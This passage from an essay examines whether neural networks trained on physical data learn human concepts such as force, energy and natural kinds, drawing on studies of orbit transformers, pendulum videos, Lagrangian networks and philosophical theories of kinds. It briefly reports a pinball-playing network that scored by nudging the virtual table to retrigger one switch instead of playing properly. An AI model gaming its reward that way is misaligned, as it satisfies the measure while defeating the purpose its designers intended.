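| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformers given more positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat the Newtonian version as the one with real understanding. They speculate that it would predict better in situations unlike its training data.

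I do not think the ellipse-fitting transformers are wrong about the orbits in their training data. For a single planet and a fixed sun, the ellipse and the planet's place and direction on it contain the same information as its position and velocity. But fitting an ellipse would give different predictions from computing the sun's pull if something disturbed the planet. A planet at distance 1 needs a speed of about 1.41 to escape, so a kick that suddenly raised its speed from 1 to 1.5 would send it away for good. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions, nearly all from before the kick, would keep the planet in orbit. A network that uses the last two positions and the sun's pull would start to follow the new path once both positions came from after the kick.

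The evidence that the transformers calculate with these quantities comes only from probes. Interventions like those Kantamneni and colleagues used on oscillator networks would be a stronger test. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler set-up than Vafa and colleagues did, with one planet and one time step. They criticize how the earlier transformer received its data, but they don't challenge the inductive-bias probe.

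### One picture from two kinds of network

A network might give the right output for every input and still have an internal structure that makes further learning difficult. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call one such structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms where it could use one, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. Kumar and colleagues suspect that standard training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, even in networks that perform very well.

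Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Researchers can also display each hidden unit's activations as a picture to see how the network builds its drawing.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from a set of 15. The software then made random changes to the networks that drew those favourites. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a version of the skull network, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture, and the two skulls look identical.

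In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some units correspond to the eyes or the mouth. The trained network's units show a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

Kumar and colleagues give good evidence against the idea that the trained network has the same neat features in other directions, as a network that stores a sum and a difference does. They looked for such directions with principal component analysis and still found disorder. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, which favours no set of axes, and the bred skull still changed in orderly ways while the trained one did not.

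Human preferences pose a harder problem. People chose the pictures from which the skull descended, so their preferences were built into the bred network, and people also judged which changes were orderly. We can explain the worry about fracture without relying on these preferences. Suppose one network computes 3|*x*| with a single weight of 3, and another uses separate weights for positive and negative *x*, both equal to 3, so their outputs are the same for every *x*. We then train both on a new example in which *x* = 2 should give 8 instead of 6. The first network changes its weight to 4 and now also gives 8 for *x* = −2, while the second changes only its weight for positive *x* and still gives 6 for *x* = −2.

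If the world is symmetric, the first network has learned from one example what the second needs two examples to learn. But if the symmetry was an accident of the earlier data, the first network is now wrong about −2. Fracture is therefore a fault only if the regularity also holds in the cases the network will be given next.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) uses the idea of gauge freedom to describe how a fractured representation and a tidier one can produce the same ordinary outputs but respond differently to interventions.

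The evidence from large language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 handled both, but Kumar and colleagues note that it may have learned either one general method or separate methods that cover more cases. They also accept that a network trained on many skulls instead of one might learn to represent symmetry.

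### Small transformers and current models

These experiments do not show that current models are bad at physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

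The orbit transformers trained only on coordinates, whereas language models train on text that already contains Newton's law and much of the physics discovered since. Astra and Opus each still solved 46 problems without web access, and Chandra and colleagues infer from this that the models have memorised large parts of the research literature. The orbit experiments therefore test whether a network finds a law by predicting raw data, not whether a language model can apply one. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 on the force task, with mostly poor results, but the models received only ten true values for each solar system and were not told that the numbers were forces.

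We also cannot tell from Astra's answers how it represents force, just as we cannot tell from a perfect drawing of a skull whether the network that drew it represents symmetry. Calculation is only one part of physics. Physicists must first construct a theory and choose a question. The one problem that no model solved was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, which is closer to what Newton did. But the solution depended on a loose reading of the question, so this single failure is weak evidence.

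### Wrong over which range?

A defender of the orbit transformer could say that it learned to predict orbits, does so almost perfectly, and never had to output a force. The same defence applies to networks that use many local rules. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of an Othello network with the rule that if a piece has just landed on square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. With enough rules like this, a network could play every possible game without mistakes, though a person might find the rules ugly.

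Physicists also use rules that hold only over a limited range. For small swings, textbooks treat the force that returns a pendulum to its lowest point as proportional to its angle from vertical, although the force is proportional to the sine of that angle. At 10 degrees the rule gives a force only 0.5 percent too large, but at 90 degrees it is 57 percent too large. A network that had learned this rule would be accurate for a grandfather clock but inaccurate for a playground swing that goes very high. Newton's law of gravity also fails over a wide enough range of conditions, since it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong.

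So the defender is right that a network is confused only relative to a range, but once we have set the range, whether the network fails within it is a matter of fact. We should set the range before the test, according to what people will use the network for. If the orbit transformer will only forecast orbits, its poor force predictions do not matter. Vafa and colleagues, however, were testing the promise of foundation models, large networks that developers expect to adapt to many tasks, so learning to predict forces was a fair test.

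Some networks also fail within the range their training was supposed to cover. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences of legal moves that would lead game-playing networks to choose an illegal one, and found them for every training method it tried. Networks trained on large collections of high-quality games looked reliable until this search exposed their mistakes. Probes that read the state of the board were little help, because the information they found was mostly unrelated to the moves the networks chose.

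Networks that model gene activity are intended partly for planning interventions. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes a study in which these networks' attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. In another study, such networks did no better than simpler methods at predicting what happens when researchers alter a gene. A network like this may be good enough to recognise a type of cell from its active genes, but a biologist deciding which gene to switch off needs to know which genes control others.

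## Mismatches that are valid alternative descriptions

Accurate predictions alone do not make a network's unfamiliar quantities an alternative description, because shortcuts can also predict well. We need evidence for three conditions:

- **Conversion:** one rule turns the network's quantities into the human ones, and another turns them back, throughout the stated range.
- **Matched interventions:** if we change the network's quantities in the way that corresponds to a change in the human ones, the output changes as the human description predicts.
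- **Use:** the network's own later layers, and not only a decoder built by researchers, work from these quantities.

When the oscillator network that stores amplitude and phase is in the state with position 3 and velocity 4, the amplitude is 5 and the phase is −0.93. To raise the position to 5 and keep the velocity at 4, we have to change the amplitude to √41, or about 6.40, and the phase to about −0.67. The network should then predict that the weight will be at −5 half a cycle later, instead of −3. If it still predicts −3, it contains the amplitude and phase but calculates from something else. We can also rebuild the activations from amplitude and phase alone, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with the matrix exponential, and check whether the network still predicts well.

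Conversion alone is weak evidence because a decoder can calculate a quantity itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose a network stores only the oscillator's starting state, (3, 4), and the time since then, 2. One decoder can calculate the present position, 3 cos 2 + 4 sin 2 ≈ 2.39, and the present velocity. Another can calculate the starting state from the present state and the time. The conversion is perfect in both directions, but the decoders are applying the law of motion, not the network. Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted translations had the same weakness, since they could calculate almost anything that the input determines. Researchers can check for this by training the same decoder on the raw input. If it does equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the network has computed.

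### Variables from video

Some of the best-known candidates for an alternative description came from videos. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, wanted a computer to find the variables that describe a moving system, without any hint about what to measure. They used videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. One frame contains 49,152 numbers, but two variables, angle and angular velocity, completely describe a single pendulum. The researchers supplied frames in pairs because a single frame does not show velocity.

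Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next pair of frames from the last pair, through a much shorter list of numbers in the middle.
2. Estimate how many independent variables this list contains by counting each point's neighbours. If the points lie on a curve, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface it quadruples the number, and with four variables it multiplies the number by 16.
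3. Train a second network to squeeze the list into exactly that many numbers and rebuild it. Chen and colleagues call these numbers neural state variables.

A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, has four state variables: an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own school, announced that the program's estimate was 4.7. Chen and colleagues explain in the preprint that they rounded estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so 4.7 became 4, whereas ordinary rounding would give 5. The method therefore used a fact about mechanics, although it was supposed to need none.

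Two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, and nothing fitted well. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones each time. The conclusion in Columbia Engineering's announcement is that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

The restarts support a weaker conclusion, that this kind of training does not favour angles and velocities. Training rewarded the second network only for rebuilding the list, and any reversible recoding of four good variables can do that equally well with a matching decoder. We should therefore expect different random starts to end in different recodings, and the result would be much the same for any system.

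The design ensures that the network uses the variables, which is one of the three conditions, because when a prediction passes through four numbers, the later layers have nothing else to work from. Predictions that repeatedly passed through the four variables were less accurate at each single step than predictions through 64 or 8,192 numbers, but they stayed sharp for longer, while the others soon became blurred or blank.

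The evidence for conversion is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer decoder to read the physical quantities from the variables, using labels for 30 percent of the data. For the double pendulum, its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. This is a rough conversion for a decoder of that size, since an error of 127 degrees per second misplaces an arm by about 13 degrees after a tenth of a second. But the four variables worked much better than the main directions of the longer lists, where the error for one velocity reached 380 degrees per second.

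Chen and colleagues also covered parts of the picture, changed the background and added noise, and predictions made through the four variables were the most robust. These tests alter only the picture of the pendulum. A matched intervention would change one of the four variables and check whether the pendulum in the predicted frames then swings as mechanics requires.

### Smoother variables

Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, re-examined the same nine systems and found that the older variables jump abruptly between frames, even though a system such as a pendulum moves smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports the same kind of disorder in variables trained without extra constraints. Zhang and colleagues trained a new network with a small module that had to predict the variables' next values, which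 favours simple laws, and a penalty on sudden changes. They then used symbolic regression to look for formulas that express the new variables in terms of angles and angular velocities.

| | Older variables | Smoother variables |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number, double pendulum (true number 4) | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Estimated number, elastic pendulum (true number 6) | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Mutual information with the human variables, double pendulum | 1.35 | 1.39 |
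| Error of the best formula, double pendulum | 0.26 | 0.007 |

Mutual information measures how much we learn about one set of variables from another. For the double pendulum, the two values differ by less than the variation between runs, so the older variables carried about as much information about the angles and velocities as the smoother ones did. The formulas, however, had an error 37 times smaller for the smoother variables. Both sets therefore convert if we accept any decoder, but only the smoother set does if we ask for one compact rule, as Hudetz's remedy for loose translations suggests.

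Even the smoother variables differ from the textbook ones. For the single pendulum, the first is −0.74 sin *θ* plus some smaller corrections, where *θ* is the angle. Zhang and colleagues chose smoothness because human variables usually have it, so the resemblance between the smoother variables and human ones is not evidence that networks converge on human physics. A variable that jumps can also be valid. For example, the oscillator's phase, if recorded between 0 and 2π, falls back to 0 once per cycle.

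For systems that nobody fully understands, even the number of variables is uncertain. Columbia Engineering reported 24 variables for the fire, but Zhang and colleagues got about 10 when they repeated the older method and 8 with their own. For the lava lamp, the original estimate was 8, and they got 5 with both methods. We do not know the right answers, but the estimate for fire changes too much with the details of the analysis to count as a discovery yet.

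### A theory made of 172 terms

Chen and colleagues asked which variables a network would find, whereas Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, supplied the variables and asked which theory the network would build from them. For each physical system, a small network takes position *x* and velocity *v* and learns a single function of them, *S*, which could be the energy, the Lagrangian or something else.

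The next layer computes the first derivatives of *S* with respect to position and velocity, *S*ₓ and *S*ᵥ, and the second derivatives *S*ₓₓ, *S*ᵥᵥ and *S*ₓᵥ. It then builds terms from the four quantities *x*, *v*, *S*ₓ and *S*ᵥ. Each quantity is used alone, multiplied by one of six factors (the second derivatives and their inverses), and multiplied by two of those factors, which gives 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms. Fu and colleagues treat the function *S* and the weights together as the network's theory.

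Both textbook formulations are among the possibilities. For the oscillator with mass and spring constant 1:

- The Hamiltonian version has *S* = *v*²/2 + *x*²/2 and predicts an acceleration of −*S*ₓ.
- The Lagrangian version has *S* = *v*²/2 − *x*²/2 and predicts an acceleration of (*S*ₓ − *S*ₓᵥ*v*)/*S*ᵥᵥ.

Both give −*x*, which is correct.

After 10,000 training steps on the oscillator alone, the network predicted acceleration with a mean squared error of 0.0003. A physicist can calculate the same acceleration with one term, but 42 of the network's 172 weights were significant, meaning they made up the first 99 percent of the layer's total weight.

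Most of what makes this theory look so foreign is redundancy. If *S* contains only squares and products of *x* and *v*, its second derivatives are constants, and many of the terms become multiples of one another. With the Hamiltonian version of *S* and *x* = 3, the terms *S*ₓ, *S*ₓₓ*x* and *x*/*S*ᵥᵥ all equal 3. The network can give any one of them a weight of −1 and the others 0, or give each a weight of −1/3, and it will predict −3 either way. This is another example of gauge freedom, here in the choice of weights. Fu and colleagues found that the network's significant terms were strongly correlated, and concluded that they mainly represent one theory.

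### What do different seeds agree on?

Fu and colleagues then trained 50 networks on each system, changing only the random seed. The individual weights varied widely. To compare the networks, they multiplied each term by its weight for 512 states and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the results varied most. In most networks, this direction accounted for over 90 percent of the variation. It was also strongly correlated between networks, apart from an occasional reversal of sign, and they concluded that two AI scientists do agree.

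The paper's appendix suggests a less interesting explanation. For the four simplest systems, the direction the networks share is mainly the true acceleration. Every network had to output the acceleration, and the weighted terms add up to it, so accurate networks would share this direction whatever their theories were. A purely Hamiltonian network and a purely Lagrangian one would both contribute −3 at *x* = 3 and −4 at *x* = 4. These contributions would be perfectly correlated, even though potential energy has opposite signs in the two functions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the networks are empirically equivalent, but very little evidence that they share a theory.

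### From energy to Lagrangian

Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on a growing set of systems: the oscillator, a pendulum, gravity along a line, an oscillator that obeys special relativity, and two invented variations on it. They added a system every 10,000 steps and kept training on the earlier ones. The same final layer had to work for every system, and the number of significant terms in the theory fell. In one network that they examined closely, the terms needed for the plain oscillator dropped from 20 to 6 as they added three more systems. Some networks that had failed on an early system succeeded once they also trained on harder ones.

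To classify the theories, the researchers fitted each learned function with a multiple of the kinetic energy plus a multiple of the potential energy. They called a theory Hamiltonian if the two multiples had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. With only the oscillator and the pendulum, over 90 percent of the networks learned Hamiltonian theories. With three or more systems, most learned Lagrangian ones.

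Fu and colleagues also tested how closely they could reproduce each textbook formula by recombining the terms of successful networks. Recombining random pairs of terms instead usually failed on new data.

| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic oscillator | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

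They inferred that only the Lagrangian description survives, and that the 172 terms appear to contain no third description of classical mechanics.

### Did the inputs choose the theory?

The networks received velocities, which Lagrangian mechanics uses, rather than the momenta that Hamiltonian mechanics needs. Velocity and momentum are equal for a slow weight of mass 1, but not for a relativistic one. If the speed of light is 1, a relativistic weight with velocity 0.6 has momentum 0.6/√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.75. At position 1, Hamilton's equations correctly give −1 as the rate of change of its momentum, but the network had to predict the rate of change of its velocity, which is −0.512. The Lagrangian formula gives this value directly. Fu and colleagues write that their coordinates prevent the Hamiltonian from reaching a low error, and that the shift is therefore not very surprising.

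This explanation works for the relativistic systems, but the shift began with the third system, gravity acting on a body of mass 1 at ordinary speeds. In that system, momentum equals velocity and both formulations predict equally well from the same inputs, so something else must have caused the networks to shift towards the Lagrangian.

The classification itself may be partly responsible. For an oscillator, the functions *x*²/2 + 0.01*v*² and *x*²/2 − 0.01*v*² both predict −*x* through the term −*S*ₓ, yet the first counts as Hamiltonian and the second as Lagrangian. Fu and colleagues note that many of the learned functions lie near this border. Random flips across the border would not produce a majority of over 90 percent, let alone reverse it, so there was probably a systematic cause, such as the details of training. Starting with harder systems made the networks rely more on *S*ₓ and *v*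 and less on *x*, which suggests that part of each theory was left over from what the network learned first.

There is a third description, at least for motion along a line, so the claim that there is none is also too strong. Let *S* = *x*²(1 − *v*²)^(3/2)/2. Then −*S*ₓ equals the relativistic oscillator's acceleration in every state, including −0.512 at position 1 and velocity 0.6, but *S* is neither the energy nor the Lagrangian. We can construct a similar function from any formula for acceleration by integrating over position. Such a function explains little, because it only restates the acceleration, but it belongs to the space that the networks were searching. Fu and colleagues list *S* as the system's potential energy, so their Hamiltonian category already includes functions that are not the physical energy.

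A fairer comparison would give the networks momenta and have them predict the rates of change of both position and momentum. Fu and colleagues propose a more general approach, in which each network learns its own coordinates before taking derivatives. If the preference for the Lagrangian disappeared, it would have come from the inputs. Even if it remained, it might not reflect a choice between rival theories, since whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are rivals depends on our definitions.

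### Laws hidden in a scoring rule

A similar dispute followed a 2009 experiment in which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used symbolic regression to search for laws in measurements of moving objects. They reported that their algorithm had found Hamiltonians, Lagrangians and other laws without prior knowledge of physics. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, still describes the algorithm this way.

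In *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, Hillar and Sommer (2012) examined the rule that scored candidate laws. The rule compares the measured ratio between two variables' rates of change with the ratio that a candidate law implies. They proved that, for systems with more than two variables, the published formula makes the two ratios equal for every candidate.

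Suppose the first variable is changing twice as fast as the second, so the measured ratio is 2. If a candidate function changes by 3 per unit of the first variable and by 5 per unit of the second, the published formula gives (5 + 3 × 2)/(3 + 5/2) = 11/5.5 = 2. If we replace 3 and 5 with 1 and 7, it gives 9/4.5, which is also 2. The formula can't be used to find a law, because every candidate function matches the measured ratio.

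The algorithm did find laws, so Hillar and Sommer inferred that it had used a different formula, with either a plus or a minus sign. The plus version expresses a consequence of Hamilton's equations, and the minus version expresses Newton's second law. They argue that the physics was in the scoring rule from the start in either case. The objection is weaker for a single oscillator, where the plus version requires only that the function stay constant over time. That requirement is more a decision to look for conserved quantities than a law of mechanics. Hillar and Sommer also had to reconstruct the formula from the published material, and *Science*, which had published the experiment, rejected their comment.

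Their reconstruction explains why Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 algorithm found the Hamiltonian of a double pendulum but not its Lagrangian. The minus version can find a Lagrangian only if the kinetic energy is a plain sum of squared velocities, but the double pendulum's kinetic energy also contains a product of the two angular velocities. Fu and colleagues' 2025 networks showed the opposite pattern on the same kind of system, scoring 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. The same physical laws applied in both studies, so the difference most likely comes from the methods.

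### Features that nobody has a name for

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the human variables. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, discusses networks that succeed where nobody knows which variables matter. Boge doubts that present networks have concepts in the full sense, and proposes that they instead develop functional concept proxies. A proxy is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others.

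One of Boge's examples is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the motion of a damped pendulum using a layer of three units. One unit came to track the damping constant and another the spring constant, while the third stayed almost inactive. In another example, Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They then reweighted the collisions so that the network could no longer detect the particle from its mass, which physicists calculate from the particles it decays into. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than guessing. In another, this happened only after they also removed the information in a second variable, which compares the directions of electrons and positrons.

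Boge attributes the network's success to proxies for mass and direction. The reweighting shows that the network depended on the information in these variables, but not that it stored them separately. A network that used two unfamiliar mixtures of them would have failed in the same way. Intervening on the network's activations could distinguish the two cases.

A proxy can also be misguided. Boge names this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Lapuschkin and colleagues found something similar in a network that beat people at a pinball video game. The network hardly used the flippers. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball triggered the same switch repeatedly. A real pinball machine would soon have ended the game for this, so the strategy was valid only within the software.

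The Actually Smart Hans Problem is the reverse case, in which a network relies on predictive features that hold up across a large body of data but that people cannot recognise. Boge argues that this could easily happen in science, because networks form proxies without guidance and nothing restricts them to features that people have noticed. SciNet's units were easy to interpret only because physicists already knew which constants to plot them against. If a network had found something as strange as spin before physicists did, they would not have known what to compare it with.

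The argument makes the problem plausible but does not show that it has occurred. SciNet and the collision network recovered known quantities. The non-robust features in photographs are predictive and unrecognisable, but they may be artifacts. Boge seems right to call the problem contingent.

A feature that can't be converted into any human quantity fails the first condition for an alternative description, however well it works. The human description is at fault here because it lacks a distinction that the network makes. To find out whether that distinction is real, researchers need data the network was not trained on.

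In a 2020 competition, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of two thirds of the test proteins to within the accuracy of laboratory measurements. This check against measurement confirms the network's outputs, but not any particular feature inside it. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding project, who wrote that an earlier version of AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly adding to our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

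Checking a single feature would take a more specific experiment. Suppose a feature responds to similar short stretches in many proteins that have no known function in common. Biologists could alter those stretches, alter others of the same length for comparison, and measure what each protein can still do. If only the first set of changes stopped the proteins from binding zinc, for example, the feature would mark a real division among proteins. If the first set made no difference, the feature might still help the network predict shapes, or it might be an artifact of the tool that found it.

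## Whether the world favours one set of categories

If two descriptions can be translated into each other without loss, any data that fit one also fit the other. People often still feel that one is better because it follows divisions that exist in the world. If the world does favour one set of categories, we might expect accurate networks to find it, and a network with unfamiliar features would be suspect even if it predicted well.

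### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. We infer that an emerald first examined in 2101 will be green. By the same reasoning, it will be grue, and therefore blue. The observations fit both predictions, but nobody expects the emerald to be blue.

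Goodman argued that whether the definition of "grue" needs a date depends on the words we start with, so the date doesn't show that "grue" is artificial. Let "bleen" describe objects that are blue and examined before 2100, or green and not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as describing objects that are grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then. Each pair of words can be defined using the other, so these definitions give us no reason to prefer one pair for prediction. Goodman favoured "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions.

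The same problem arises for a network trained only on photographs taken before 2100. A rule for green and a rule for grue give the same training error, so something other than the data has to determine what the network predicts for photographs from 2101. The network's design may do this. For example, a network that never receives the date cannot represent grue.

W. V. Quine suggested in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that people have an innate sense of similarity, which evolution shaped. Our ancestors survived partly because things that looked alike to them, such as two poisonous berries, tended to behave alike. This explains why our guesses have worked so far. But natural selection cannot have favoured green over a version of grue whose date is still in the future, because both would have led our ancestors to eat the same berries. The theory of evolution also rests on induction, so using it to justify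 induction would be circular. Quine accepted this because he thought philosophy had no firmer starting point than science.

Quine also thought that science could outgrow our innate sense of similarity. Colour helps people find food but matters little in physics. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo. In a mature science, the general idea of similarity can disappear, as when chemists compare substances by molecular structure. If Quine is right, a network whose concepts don't follow everyday categories may only be doing what scientists did.

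Freiesleben points out that networks could also provide evidence about Quine's theory. If they grouped things into the same kinds as people do, this would suggest that people also form such concepts by solving prediction problems, not through an innate ability to find natural kinds.

### Theories of natural kinds

David Lewis argued in 1983 that a small number of properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that things which share them really are alike. Other properties can be defined from these, and the longer the definition, the less natural the property. Theodore Sider extended the idea in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. The inhabitants ignore this boundary and divide the universe along a different plane, into regions they call "bred" and "rue". Sider thinks they are making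 a mistake even if everything they believe is true.

On Sider's view, a network's concepts could yield perfect predictions and translate perfectly into human terms, yet still fail to match the world's structure. But it is hard to see how anyone would find this out. Sider advises us to believe in the structure that our best theories need, which doesn't help if two equally good theories use different quantities.

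Richard Boyd's account ties natural kinds more closely to prediction. A typical cat has fur, retractable claws and a purr. No single feature is essential, since a hairless cat is still a cat, but the features tend to occur together because cats share ancestors and interbreed. We can therefore observe some of the features and infer the rest. Boyd calls such a kind a homeostatic property cluster. He thinks that what scientists in a field are trying to explain partly determines which clusters count as kinds. If he is right, networks with different tasks could have different natural categories, as long as real causes hold each cluster together.

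John Dupré defends many overlapping classifications. Older botanical systems placed onions and garlic in the lily family with tulips, while cooks have good reasons to separate them from tulips. In Dupré's view, both groupings reflect real similarities, and neither is the only correct one. He would expect accurate networks with different tasks to have different internal concepts.

Laura Franklin-Hall proposed in 2015 that natural kinds are the categories that would serve a wide range of inquirers with different aims and abilities. A jeweller, an electrician and a toxicologist can all use the category "copper", but probably only the jeweller needs "reddish metals". On her theory, kinds depend on usefulness, but not specifically to people. Researchers can test this theory more directly than the others by experimenting on networks, because they can vary a network's aims and abilities.

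### From the structure of the world to shared concepts

The argument that Freiesleben criticised starts from tasks that people and networks share. A more ambitious argument starts from the world:

1. The world has structure that some categories capture better than others.
2. Learners that capture this structure predict better.
3. Training finds the categories that predict better.
4. Human science has found them too.

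If all four premises are true, networks and scientists should end up with much the same categories. Lewis and Sider accept the first premise without qualification. Boyd and Dupré would accept it only relative to a purpose, and that qualification weakens the conclusion when networks and scientists have different purposes.

The second premise fails for green and grue, and for any other pair of descriptions that convert into each other. It becomes more plausible for learners with limited memory and data, because they need categories that make the rules short. But which categories do this depends on what the learner can already calculate easily. For the oscillator, amplitude and phase give simpler rules than position and velocity, provided the learner can convert back with sines and cosines.

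The orbit transformers are a counterexample to the third premise, since they predicted almost perfectly without finding Newton's law. The history of science raises doubts about the fourth. Chemists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and some present categories may be just as mistaken. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion holds only up to translation between equivalent sets of quantities, because physicists have described the same mechanics with Newton's, Lagrange's and Hamilton's.

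The universality hypothesis, which Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020), is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It compares networks only with one another. They found detectors for curves and edges in several image classifiers, but described their evidence as anecdotal. Researchers also notice familiar features more easily, so a list of shared features will probably make the networks look more human than they are. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested the hypothesis on networks that combine the operations of a mathematical group, with mixed results. They reported that all the networks used features from one family, but that which of those features each network learned was arbitrary.

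### What natural latents guarantee

John Wentworth and David Lorell have proved a result about when two learners must share a quantity. A latent variable is a quantity that a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Suppose two learners make the same predictions about two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use different latent variables. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

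- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

A bag holds two types of coin, one that lands heads 20 percent of the time and one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. We draw a coin and toss it 200 times. Let *X*₁ be the first hundred tosses and *X*₂ the second hundred. The type of coin meets the mediation condition, because the first hundred tosses help us predict the second hundred only by revealing the type. It very nearly meets the redundancy condition too, because we can tell the type from either hundred alone, which will contain about 20 heads or about 80.

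Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one learner has a natural latent variable, the other learner's latent variables determine it, provided they meet the mediation condition. Suppose the conditions hold exactly. Let *R* be the natural latent variable and *M* the other learner's latent variables. By redundancy, *R* = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂) for some functions *f* and *g*. Once *M* is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So *R* doesn't vary once *M* is fixed, which means *M* determines it. We can therefore calculate the type of coin from the other learner's variables, however strange they are. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately, as they do here.

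If both learners have natural latent variables, each learner's variables determine the other's, so the theorem guarantees conversion in both directions. It does not guarantee a compact rule for the conversion or favour one description over another. For example, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be recordings of two different cycles of an undisturbed oscillator. The starting position and velocity are natural latent variables, but so are their sum and difference, and the amplitude and phase.

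The theorem also assumes that the learners make the same predictions and divide their observations in the same way. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world contains many such variables and that they largely match human concepts. The theorem does not prove this further, empirical claim.

### Do pictures and captions lead to the same representation?

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, which here stand for data such as pictures and text.

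Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument concerns how often events occur together. Suppose dogs appear in 10 percent of scenes, leashes in 5 percent and both in 4 percent. If dogs and leashes were unrelated, both would appear in only 0.5 percent of scenes, so they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. The paper shows that certain idealised learners learn to represent the similarity of two things as the logarithm of this ratio, plus a constant. A learner that sees only photographs and one that reads only captions would therefore learn the same similarities, but only if the photographs and captions record exactly the same events.

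Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four researchers on Huh's paper, doubts that different AI models converge on the same representation of reality. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* reports his objection that the pictures and captions in Huh's experiment contained very similar information by design. Efros points out that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue, which suggests that pictures carry information that text leaves out.

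The experiment used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, Huh found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly and the ten captions nearest to the picture's own caption in a language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. The overlap rose as language models became better at predicting text, but it was still small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one typical pair of models, or between one and two neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

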